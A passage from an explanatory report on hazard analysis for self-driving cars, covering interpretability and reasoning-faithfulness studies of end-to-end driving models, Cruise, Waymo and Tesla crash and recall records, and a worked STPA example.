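where most entries of *z* are zero. Each entry that is not zero is a "feature" that is active in the scene. To name a feature, researchers look at the scenes in which it is most active. If nearly all of them show a car directly ahead, they call it a "car ahead" feature.

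Unlike a probe, this method can find things nobody was looking for. Motzkus and Bernhard trained a dictionary of 256 features on GTRS, which rates candidate trajectories separately for collisions, progress, traffic lights and other criteria. They found that "car ahead" features influenced all these ratings, including the one for traffic lights. They attribute this to the model learning to use a close vehicle in front as a clue to the light, because such a vehicle often means a junction. This is a plausible interface hazard, since a car might follow the vehicle in front through a light that has just turned red. But they did not show such a case, and the planner's actual traffic-light score was 0.9987 out of 1.

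They then switched off three features that seemed to have a bad influence on several ratings:

| Score (0 to 1) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

This changed the planner's behaviour without retraining it, and the overall score also exceeded the 0.524 that GTRS reached without a dictionary. Part of the gain came from more cautious driving. The more serious gap for hazard analysis is that Motzkus and Bernhard chose the three features by their influence and did not say what any of them represents, so they did not learn in which situations the planner had been dangerous.

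The dictionary also only approximates the model. It reproduced 99.5 per cent of the variation in the model's internal numbers, but inserting it still lowered the overall score from 0.524 to about 0.496. The remaining 0.5 per cent evidently matters for driving, and it could easily contain a rare hazard.

A feature's name can also be a poor guide to its effect. Gagvani and colleagues trained dictionaries on a planner that uses a single front camera and recordings from Waymo. They edited images so that a green light turned red, or a stop sign or pedestrian appeared, and noted which features responded. Separately, they turned up each of these features and measured how much harder the planner braked. If the features that respond to a red light are the ones that make the model brake, the two measurements should agree. They agreed in direction in 61 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 50.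 The correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the image explained about 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on braking. The researchers acknowledge that some features that respond to the image "do not translate cleanly into braking behavior". All these tests were open-loop.

### Models that explain themselves

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a sentence giving a reason for each manoeuvre before they generate the trajectory. Engineers can't rely on that sentence to learn the real reason, because the part of the model that generates the trajectory also has access to the visual features and can generate it from those alone.

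*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) explains that a match between a model's stated reasons and its trajectory is necessary, but not sufficient, to show that the model acts on those reasons. A car might write "turn left" and then turn left because of a navigation instruction, even though the words had no effect on the trajectory.

An early test, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), compared models trained in different ways and reported that removing the car's motion and navigation data greatly worsened planning, whereas removing the reasoning made little difference. But this comparison does not show whether a particular finished model uses the reasoning it writes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, therefore edited the written reasoning of four finished models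 and kept the images the same. They tested ORION on 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and the two Alpamayo models on 349 driving events from NVIDIA's own data. They tested AutoVLA on both datasets, and the table gives its results on the NVIDIA data.

The edits included deleting the reason, replacing it with meaningless filler, and rewriting the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Because a model may react to any change of wording, the researchers subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. The table shows how far the trajectory moved on average, in metres. For scale, the last row shows the effect of blanking the cameras.

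| Change | Alpamayo-1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason deleted | 0.005 | 0.219 | 0.667 | 0.178 |
| Meaningless filler | 0.098 | 0.027 | 0.440 | 0.194 |
| Decision from another scene | 0.475 | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.022 |
| Decision rewritten | 0.639 | 0.483 | 0.261 | −0.018 |
| Decision negated | 0.600 | 0.101 | 0.037 | 0.107 |
| Cameras blanked | 3.28 | 3.24 | 2.58 | 2.41 |

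AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to most changes of meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to changes of meaning, but the three edits to its decision moved the trajectory only 14 to 19 per cent as far as blanking the cameras did. Deleting its reason had no more effect than paraphrasing it. The model can apparently plan without a stated reason, but a false one can still push it off its path, so errors in the explanation are an additional hazard.

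Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction stated in each model's text, left or right, with the unedited trajectory. AutoVLA's trajectory ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, slightly worse than a coin toss. The measure is crude, since a car that moves a little to the left on a road that bends right may still end up on the right. Even so, AutoVLA's trajectories matched its text far more often than Alpamayo-1.5's did, although changing the text's meaning affected AutoVLA's trajectories less. One likely reason is that AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, which can shape both the text and the trajectory.

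In another test, the researchers erased from the camera images the object that a model's explanation had given as the reason for its trajectory. The new explanations stopped mentioning the object, but the trajectory did not always change to match. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to move right because of a stopped truck. When the researchers erased the truck, the model's explanation changed to moving left, but its trajectory stayed about the same.

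*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber's AV Labs, found the same contrast in the CARLA simulator. Inserting a reason that ORION had once given for braking shortened the distance it planned to travel over three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. Inserting the same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and inserting the word "depicts" repeatedly shortened it by 0.85 metres. ORION's words still matched its actions better than Alpamayo's did.

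Alpamayo-1.5 reacted to what the inserted text meant. When Nguyen and colleagues kept inserting a sentence about a car ahead while the model drove on an empty road, after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20.1 metres less than it otherwise would have. This effect was much stronger than the one Cercola and colleagues found with stopped vehicles, where a completely different explanation barely changed the planned distance. The setting may account for much of the difference. Alpamayo was trained on real recordings, so the simulator's images differed from its training data and probably influenced it less, and nothing on the road contradicted the text. Nguyen and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds.

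Both studies found that Alpamayo-1.5 depends more on the content of its words than the older R1 does. Manalu and colleagues write that the two differ only in an extra stage of training with rewards, which would make that stage the cause. Nguyen and colleagues report that the newer model also has a stronger language component and more training data, so the cause is less certain. They add that NVIDIA has reported its own measurements of how well words and actions agree but has not published the method.

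Engineers might still be able to use changes in a model's explanations as a warning. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), both of NVIDIA, added noise, fog and lighting changes to the camera images of 1,996 scenes. When Alpamayo-R1's explanation changed, its trajectory moved on average 5.3 times as far as when the explanation stayed the same. They report averages of 21.8 and 4.1 metres, but their formula appears to combine all 64 points of the trajectory into one distance. If so, the typical shift per point was about 2.7 metres (21.8 ÷ √64) when the explanation changed and 0.5 metres when it stayed the same.

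The signal is imprecise. A single different word counted as a change, and darkening the images changed 39 per cent of explanations while increasing the average trajectory error by only 0.05 metres. The signal also doesn't show that the explanations affected the trajectory, because bad images can disturb both. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) describes a similar problem for perception and planning, where weather or traffic density affects both and creates a correlation that looks causal. A signal can still be a useful warning without being a cause. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies monitors that compare Alpamayo-1.5's reasons with its trajectory while it drives. Such a monitor may catch a dangerous moment, but engineers would still have to work out what went wrong.

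### What an analyst could write down

An analyst recording a hazard needs a named condition, a trigger that others can reproduce, and a consequence for the car. The table compares several findings with Uber's track reset, which anyone with access to the rules could have read.

| Finding | Named condition | Reproducible trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's track reset | An object's label changes | Any object whose label keeps switching | The predictor loses its past movement |
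| Altered forecasts (Jeon and colleagues) | Another vehicle enters the car's path | Only by editing internal numbers | The plan changes in about six scenes in ten |
| "Car ahead" features (Motzkus and Bernhard) | A vehicle is close in front | None yet | A rating changes; no violation shown |
| Three features switched off (Motzkus and Bernhard) | None | Switching them off | Fewer collisions, less progress |
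| Red-light edits (Gagvani and colleagues) | The light turns red | An edited image | In the published example, the car correctly plans to stop |
| Rewritten reasons (Manalu and colleagues) | A false stated decision | Only by editing the text | The trajectory moves; danger not assessed |

No finding from inside a model supplies all three for a dangerous behaviour, though one case from Nguyen and colleagues comes close. On an empty suburban route, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that were not there, got stuck, and failed to finish in all four trials. When the researchers replaced its words with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time. The condition could be read in the text and reproduced on the route, and a car that stops for no reason is a hazard to the traffic behind. But this happened in a simulator unlike the model's training data, so it may never happen on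 a road.

Tests that change only the scene did better. Cercola and colleagues supplied all three by adding a stopped car to the lane. Jeon and colleagues did too by removing all other traffic, after which models left the road more often, even though an empty road should be easier. Neither finding required looking inside the network. Internal methods seem most useful for suggesting which scenes to build. Given the "car ahead" finding, for instance, engineers could film or simulate the same red light with and without a vehicle close in front and check whether the car still stops.

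With written rules, an engineer can also know when the search is complete, because the rules form a finite list. Motzkus and Bernhard consider a complete list of named features generally infeasible, since not every feature corresponds to a clear concept. The names may also no longer fit after the model is retrained. Researchers train a dictionary on one fixed version of a model, so they would have to check the old names or start again.

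In practice, the advantage of written rules is smaller, because engineers also have to work out how the rules combine, which nobody at Uber did in time. A hypothetical system with 1,000 rules has 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs to consider, and the Tempe crash involved more than two rules. Most pairs never interact, and engineers can often find the ones that do by tracing the messages, but this adds work. Modular stacks also contain trained networks, and nobody could have learned from reading Uber's code that the classifier would keep reclassifying a woman pushing a bicycle.

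Another approach is to check the network's output against readable rules. In *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026), a language model lists facts about the scene, such as the traffic light and the free distance ahead, and a rule-based check removes or shortens any proposed path that conflicts with them. Engineers can trace each change to a stated fact. But the limit on free distance helped mainly in scenes where the planner was already failing, and it made the driving worse in others. The check also shows only why a path was rejected or shortened, not why the planner proposed it.

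## What do crashes, recalls and investigations show about each kind of stack?

Researchers chose or built most of the hazards in the experiments on jointly trained models. To learn which hazards have arisen on public roads, we have to rely on documents that companies and regulators wrote for other purposes. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if it has already installed a software update that fixes the defect. NHTSA also opens its own investigations, which begin as preliminary evaluations and may become engineering analyses. A standing order requires companies to report many crashes that involve automated driving.

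### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk at about 22 mph and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then drove on for about 6 metres with her trapped underneath. Cruise (2024) released a redacted analysis of the crash by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired.

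According to Exponent, the stack's collision detector registered the impact and used the woman's track to work out which side of the car had struck her. She was so close to the bumper that the lidars could detect only one raised leg, and the track did not match her real position. The detector therefore classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had specified a milder response to side impacts than to frontal ones, so the car had to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but Cruise's map had the lane's edge mislabelled, so the stack did not accept the position and the car moved off again 0.05 seconds after it had stopped.

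The robotaxi reached 7.7 mph while dragging the woman. It stopped because her body held back one wheel and the stack treated the uneven wheel speeds as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 30 metres, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, an independent analysis (Koopman, 2024). A left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never tracked them.

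Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The mislabelled map was an ordinary error, but the rest of the sequence fits the definition of an interface hazard. It is reasonable for a collision detector to use the tracker's output, and for a car to clear the road after being scraped from the side. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to design the car this way. The danger arose because the car's response depended on a "side impact" label based on a poor track. The published version does not show whether the detector also estimated how reliable the label was. Cruise blacked out parts of the detector's description and nearly all of two later sections, including their headings.

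The stack had also failed to use an earlier warning. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the stack's predicted paths for the two of them already pointed to a collision. But the planner compared each path only with the Cruise car's own trajectory, and no part of the stack was designed to compare the two paths with each other.

Exponent's figures suggest that the Cruise car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her, although Exponent concluded that it might still have hit her. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided her by braking as late as 0.78 seconds before contact. Koopman also argues that the car had time to stop, and advises readers to assume that the commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

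Cruise's conduct supports that advice. The company left the dragging out of its first two reports to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*. Exponent's analysis is an appendix to a law firm's report. Smith (2024) points out that the firm had both Cruise and GM as clients, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions.

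According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025), Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that an updated car would have stayed stationary in the same situation. Cruise has since ceased operations, so there is little road evidence of whether the repair worked.

### Vehicles that move in two parts

On 23 March 2023, just over six months before the dragging, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus. According to the company's explanation, quoted by InsideEVs, the stack detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop, but the rear section then blocked the car's view of the front. The stack kept predicting the bus's movement from the expected motion of the hidden front section, and when the bus slowed, the car braked too late.

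This is nearly the reverse of the track reset in the Tempe crash. Uber's stack discarded past positions that it needed, while Cruise's stack kept relying on a part of the bus it could no longer detect, even though the part in full view was slowing down. A general rule to keep an object's history would not have prevented the bus crash, because the stack also needed a way to give the visible section more weight.

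Cruise had updated all 300 affected systems by 25 March 2023, two days after the collision, according to NHTSA (2023). The company described the mechanism in its account of the defect, but the cause field in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) contains only "NR".

Waymo reported a related error in February 2024, when it recalled its software after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an angle. Waymo said its software mispredicted the pickup's motion because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions.

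### An old feature and a new predictor

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped for school buses that were loading or unloading children, then drove on while the buses still had their red lights flashing or their stop arms out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this to two parts of its software.

Waymo's software had for some time included a feature that keeps the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses, and this feature had not made cars move while they were waiting for a school bus. Waymo then introduced a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, in a release dated 20 August that it deployed widely in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a waiting car was in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the older feature made the car move.

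A car should usually make way for a bus, and the new predictor may well have been better on average. Waymo does not say what the predictor forecast for the stationary buses, whether the company retrained or rewrote it, or why making way took priority over the flashing lights. Even so, this is the clearest published case of an interface hazard that appeared because a company changed one part of its stack.

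As at Uber, readable interfaces between the parts did not help engineers catch the danger in time. Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, after its cars had begun to pass buses.

Waymo's remedy stopped the software from prioritizing making way over waiting for the school bus. The company installed it in all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November. It reported no collisions and 12 related traffic citations, the last on 14 November. The Austin school district counted 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo assured it on 5 November that updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update.

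NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. The preliminary account does not mention how the car's own software had classified the lights or how heavily it weighted the answer.

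The behaviour had therefore returned in January, but this time the error arose between the software and a person, not between two parts of the software as it had in the autumn. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Talk1370 reported that the agency also added an incident of 25 March 2026 to its investigation.

### Two recalls that explain less

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. Detection seems to have worked and evidently affected the car's speed, but it is unclear why the car only slowed. The planner may have received no estimate of depth, or it may have treated a full stop on a fast road as more dangerous than driving through the water. Waymo limits the defect to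 "higher speed roadways", which fits the second possibility but does not establish it.

Waymo's interim remedy for the 3,791 affected systems used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It did not change the driving decision itself. In May the company was still working on the final remedy.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns Waymo cars driving into motorway construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into these zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had introduced operational measures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

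Waymo wrote that the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other motorway hazards "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone. The first is an interaction, in which the software has the right information but weighs it wrongly, and the second is a detection error. Readers can't tell from "and/or" which applied to which car. Waymo addressed both by improving the recognition of construction zones, giving them higher priority and making the cars slow down when they might be in one. It updated 3,871 systems by 29 June.

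### The Tesla investigations

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is the most widely used driving system whose developer describes it as end-to-end. Tesla requires the person in the driver's seat to supervise it at all times. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations committed with FSD engaged, covering nearly 2.9 million vehicles. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. In the two main patterns it describes, cars entered junctions against a red light or moved into lanes for oncoming traffic.

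Some of the cars stopped completely at the red light before driving on. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the system never responded to the junction, but leaves many others. Some drivers complained that FSD had failed to detect the state of the light or display it correctly. A wrong display would suggest a perception error, but a correct one would be little help in identifying the cause.

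Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so an engineer could try to reproduce the failure there. Most experiments on a model's internal features have not offered that opportunity. The location alone doesn't establish the cause, which might be signals hung at an unusual angle or a green light for a neighbouring lane. NHTSA states that Tesla acted to fix the problem at this junction but doesn't describe what Tesla changed.

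The count later rose to at least 80 violations, according to 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla's FSD after 80 traffic-law violations*, a secondary report. NHTSA sent Tesla a formal request for information on 3 December 2025. In March 2026, Electrek reported that the investigation was still running, alongside a separate inquiry into how Tesla reports crashes.

The other investigation concerns crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 2.4 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. Electrek reported that the agency was examining six more incidents.

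This time NHTSA names a part, Tesla's degradation detection system, which should detect when glare, dust or something similar impairs the cameras and then warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In additional crashes identified through Tesla's answers, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

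Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system in June 2024. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Almost 21 months after development began, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

The crashes are also weak evidence about joint training, because NHTSA does not state which version of FSD each car was running. Tesla began releasing an end-to-end version to customers in early 2024, after the fatal crash in November 2023.

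Tesla's robotaxis in Austin would be a better comparison with Waymo's cars, but in 2025 Tesla had the written descriptions of the robotaxis' crashes withheld as confidential business information. Without those descriptions, a crash entry can show that a robotaxi hit something but not why.

### Mechanisms and behaviours

If readable interfaces make failures easier to explain, the documents should identify the mechanism behind a modular stack's failure but describe only the behaviour of a jointly trained system. The table compares the cases that a filing, an investigation or a commissioned analysis describes in enough detail to compare.

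| Case | Explanation given | Remedy | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, articulated bus | Prediction relied on the hidden front section | Software update | No further collision reported in the filing |
| Cruise, dragging | A poor track led to a "side impact" label and a pullover | Software update to keep the car stationary | Cruise ceased operations |
| Waymo, school buses | A new predictor triggered an older feature | Waiting for the bus takes priority | Cars passed buses again, once after a wrong human answer |
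| Waymo, flooding | The car detected water but only slowed | Restrictions on where and when cars drive | Final remedy pending in May 2026 |
| Waymo, construction zones | Wrong priority, failed recognition, or both | Operational measures, then a software update | Cars entered zones again before the software update |
| Tesla, traffic violations | Behaviour only | Unspecified action at one junction | Investigation still open in March 2026 |
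| Tesla, poor visibility | A separate warning system failed; vehicles ahead lost or undetected | Update to the warning system | Might have affected three of nine crashes |

The three most complete explanations all concern stacks with identifiable parts, which supports the hypothesis. But Waymo's flooding recall explains little more than NHTSA's documents on Tesla do. NHTSA could name Tesla's degradation detection system because Tesla had designed it as a separate part with a stated purpose, but the agency did not explain why the driving model lost track of the vehicles ahead.

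The type of document probably accounts for much of the contrast. The Cruise and Waymo explanations come from the companies or their consultants, who had already searched internal data for a cause. The Tesla documents come from a regulator that was still investigating. NHTSA's opening documents on Cruise and Waymo contained just as little about causes. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) described the problem only as traffic violations around school buses, and Waymo explained the mechanism nearly two months later. When NHTSA began to investigate Cruise, it wrote that the cars might not be exercising appropriate caution around pedestrians. A fair test would need a recall report on a jointly trained model, written after the developer had looked for the cause.

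Even a recall report may omit the cause. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause, but Waymo left it blank in all three of its reports. It did describe a mechanism elsewhere in the school bus report. How much the public learns therefore depends partly on what a company chooses to disclose. Cruise released its detailed analysis only after California had suspended its permits.

The remedies are even harder to classify as changed rules or retraining. Waymo decided on 30 October to deploy its school-bus fix and began installing it six days later, outside its normal release schedule. The timing and the description of a changed priority suggest that engineers edited a rule or a setting, but Waymo doesn't confirm this. Neither Cruise's statement about the dragging nor NHTSA's account of the junction in Joppa shows what kind of change the company involved made.

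The record of repeat failures after fixes does not clearly favour either design. Waymo had the most specific explanation and made a targeted repair, yet its cars passed school buses again. Koopman counts two failed fixes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. But at least in the January incident, the original fault may have stayed fixed, since the car waited until a person gave it the wrong answer. For Tesla, the published documents do not show whether violations at the Joppa junction stopped.

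### Why crash rates cannot settle the question

Even with millions of cars on the road, comparing how often each system crashes can't replace studying the mechanisms, because the systems differ in much more than how their developers trained them.

A supervising driver can lower or raise the number of recorded crashes. A Tesla driver can brake before the car's mistake causes a crash, and the mistake then appears in federal data only if the driver complains. But the driver may also pay less attention because the car usually drives well, and so miss a mistake that leads to a crash. Waymo's cars have no supervising driver to intervene, so when one passes a stopped school bus, it is recorded as a violation.

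Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo's and Cruise's cars also use lidar and radar, so a Tesla crash in low sun may reflect the missing sensors more than the joint training. More sensors don't guarantee that a stack will use them well. In the Cruise dragging, the camera could see the woman's legs, but the collision detector depended on lidar tracking.

The fleets and the quality of the records differ too. NHTSA's investigations cover more than two million Teslas, while Waymo's recalls each cover fewer than 4,000 systems. Waymo owns all the cars in its recalls and can search their data. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The school bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arm, but few junctions have comparable cameras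 to record a Tesla running a red light.

The companies also do not divide neatly into two designs. Exponent describes Cruise's predictor as an "end-to-end deep learning-based" model, although it was one module in a larger stack. Waymo now also uses joint training, and it does not say in its recall reports how it trained the software involved.

The rates are disputed even for one company and one behaviour. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman roughly calculated that they committed school-bus violations perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, called the data analysis behind Tesla's safety claims for FSD "weak and misleading".

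Perfect records would still leave a statistical problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that interface hazards cause 5 per cent of the crashes in a modular fleet, and that joint training removes all of them and changes nothing else. If each fleet has *n* crashes, chance alone typically shifts the ratio of their crash rates by about √(2/n). For a difference of 5 per cent to be twice as large as that, each fleet would need about

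n = 2 × (2 ÷ 0.05)² = 3,200 crashes

Both fleets would also have to drive the same distance in the same conditions, with the same sensors and supervision. One of NHTSA's two Tesla documents lists 14 crashes, and the other lists 9.

A large difference in crash rates would be easier to detect and would matter a great deal to anyone choosing a car. It still would not show what happened to a particular hazard, because the rate combines crashes from every cause. A jointly trained model could brake sooner for people crossing the road but run more red lights, and its crash rate might not change.

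## What can hazard analysis say when the driving model is treated as a single controller?

Crash rates combine every cause, and a recall report describes a hazard only after it has appeared on the road. Engineers can start hazard analysis earlier. They name an outcome to prevent, work out which commands could lead to it, and look for reasons the system might give those commands. STPA, which grew out of Leveson's theory of interaction accidents, doesn't need failure rates for this. But the last step requires some knowledge of how a controller reaches its decisions, and engineers know little about how a jointly trained model does so.

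The simplest way to apply STPA to an end-to-end driving model is to treat the whole model as one controller. Kou and colleagues find this too coarse, but it shows how much an analyst can establish without looking inside the network.

### The four steps of STPA

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps. Step 1 is to list the losses to prevent, such as death or injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard here means a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. For example, "the car is too close to a person" is a hazard, and brake failure is only one possible cause of it. An analyst who started with brake failure might never consider a car that hits someone even though its brakes work.

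Step 2 is to draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. Each controller has a process model, which is its information about the thing it controls and the surroundings, and a control algorithm, which uses that information to select a command. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a Mars lander that crashed. Its computer shut down the engines because its process model wrongly showed that the spacecraft had landed. The same command would have been correct after a real landing. STPA analysts call the contents of a process model "beliefs", even for a brake computer that stores only a few values.

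Step 3 is to find the unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller does not give it when it should.
- The controller gives it when it shouldn't, or in the wrong amount or direction.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command lasts too long or ends too soon.

Leveson and Thomas call these categories "provably complete". An analyst can still overlook a situation in which one of them applies.

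Step 4 is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might have no effect. A controller may give an unsafe command because it breaks down, gets a bad instruction from another controller, has a flawed control algorithm, or has a process model that doesn't match reality.

### A person in the car's path

Suppose that a jointly trained model receives camera images and the car's speed, and outputs a new trajectory ten times a second. The loss to prevent is the death or injury of someone outside the car. The hazard is that the car does not keep a safe distance from a person on the road, and a safe distance means that the car can stop 2 metres short of the person. A simplified control structure contains four controllers:

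| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model | A trajectory | Camera images, the car's speed |
| Motion controller | Brake, steering and motor commands that follow the trajectory | Wheel speeds, brake pressure |
| Factory-fitted emergency braking | Full braking | Its own radar and camera |
| Human supervisor | Braking, steering, switching the model off | The view of the road, warnings from the car |

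Yang, Di and colleagues separate planning from execution in a similar way in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, which analyses a motorway pilot for a real vehicle project. In their diagram, the lowest controller only has to stay close to the trajectory it receives, and the controller above it is responsible for that trajectory's safety. In this example, that responsibility falls on the driving model.

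A trajectory command contains no separate instruction to brake. The model brakes by proposing lower speeds for the next few seconds, so "the model does not brake" means the proposed speeds stay the same or rise.

To judge whether braking comes too late, the analyst needs a time limit. Suppose the car travels at 15 metres per second, about 34 mph, when a person steps into its path 30 metres ahead. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², it needs

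15² ÷ (2 × 7) = 16.1 metres

to stop. With the margin of 2 metres, that leaves 11.9 metres, which the car covers in about 0.8 seconds. If the camera takes 0.1 seconds to deliver an image and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the model has 0.4 seconds left to change its trajectory. The analyst can now fill in the four forms:

| Form | Unsafe control action | Constraint on the car |
|---|---|---|
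| Missing | The model does not brake when a person is in the car's path | The car must brake whenever it would otherwise come within 2 metres of a person |
| Wrongly given | The model brakes too weakly to stop 2 metres short of the person | The car must brake hard enough to stop 2 metres short |
| Wrongly given | The model brakes hard on a clear road with another car close behind | The car must not brake hard on a clear road when another car is close behind |
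| Mistimed | The model takes more than 0.4 seconds to start braking for the person 30 metres ahead | The brakes must take effect within 0.8 seconds of the person stepping out |
| Wrong duration | The model stops braking while the person is still in the path | The car must keep braking until it has stopped or the person has left the path |

Each constraint forbids the corresponding unsafe control action. Leveson and Thomas insist that an unsafe control action should refer to the true state of the world rather than the controller's beliefs. The table therefore uses "when a person is in the car's path" instead of "when the model has detected a person", because the second wording would not require the model to brake for people it failed to detect. This step is the same for a jointly trained model, a modular stack and a human driver, since the situation and the command can both be observed from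 outside the controller.

The analyst must also link every unsafe control action to a hazard. The hazard in this example concerns pedestrians, so it doesn't cover braking hard for no reason with a car close behind, which endangers the people in that car. Leveson and Thomas advise adding a hazard in such cases. The analysis then also covers rear-end collisions, which are the usual reason for suppression rules.

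The last row of the table needs particular care when a model replaces its trajectory every tenth of a second. Each trajectory may look reasonable on its own even though the car brakes for two cycles, speeds up for three and brakes again, so a tester has to examine the whole sequence. The Cruise car in San Francisco gave an unsafe command of this kind when it stopped and then drove on with a woman underneath.

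Engineers can test constraints like these. They can move a dummy into the road 30 metres ahead of the car and measure the time until the brakes take effect. But the entries have to be specific. Yang and colleagues' preliminary list includes the failure to provide a steering or speed command "while avoiding objects on the highway", but it gives no distance or speed, so a tester could not yet say whether a given car had passed.

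Specifying a constraint precisely does not ensure that a trained model will satisfy it. A programmer can write a rule that makes the car brake whenever a measured distance falls below a limit. With a jointly trained model, developers can only use training to make such braking more likely, then check how often the model brakes in time.

### Which causes can the analyst still name?

In step 4, the analyst takes the mistimed command and looks for reasons the car might brake too late. The table also includes scenarios in which the model reacts in time but the car does not.

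| Possible cause | Where it lies | Can the analyst complete the scenario? |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun blinds the camera | Sensor | Yes |
| The images arrive half a second late | Sensor connection | Yes |
| A parked van hides the person until she is 15 metres away | Missing feedback | Yes |
| The model receives no signal that the road is icy | Missing feedback | Yes |
| The brakes respond slowly | Actuator | Yes |
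| Emergency braking and the motion controller send conflicting commands | Between two controllers | Yes |
| The images show the person, but the model gives them too little weight | Inside the model | Only in general terms |
| The model has discarded the person's earlier movement | Inside the model | Only if someone can read what it stores |
| The model needs too much certainty before it brakes | Inside the model | Only in general terms |

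The scenarios outside the model survive intact, and the analyst can calculate their effects. If the images arrive half a second late, the car travels another 7.5 metres before it brakes. It would otherwise have stopped 2 metres short, so it now lacks 5.5 metres and hits the person at

√(2 × 7 × 5.5) = 8.8 metres per second

or about 20 mph. Engineers can act on this by setting a limit on the age of an image and slowing the car when the camera exceeds it. None of this requires any knowledge of the model's weights.

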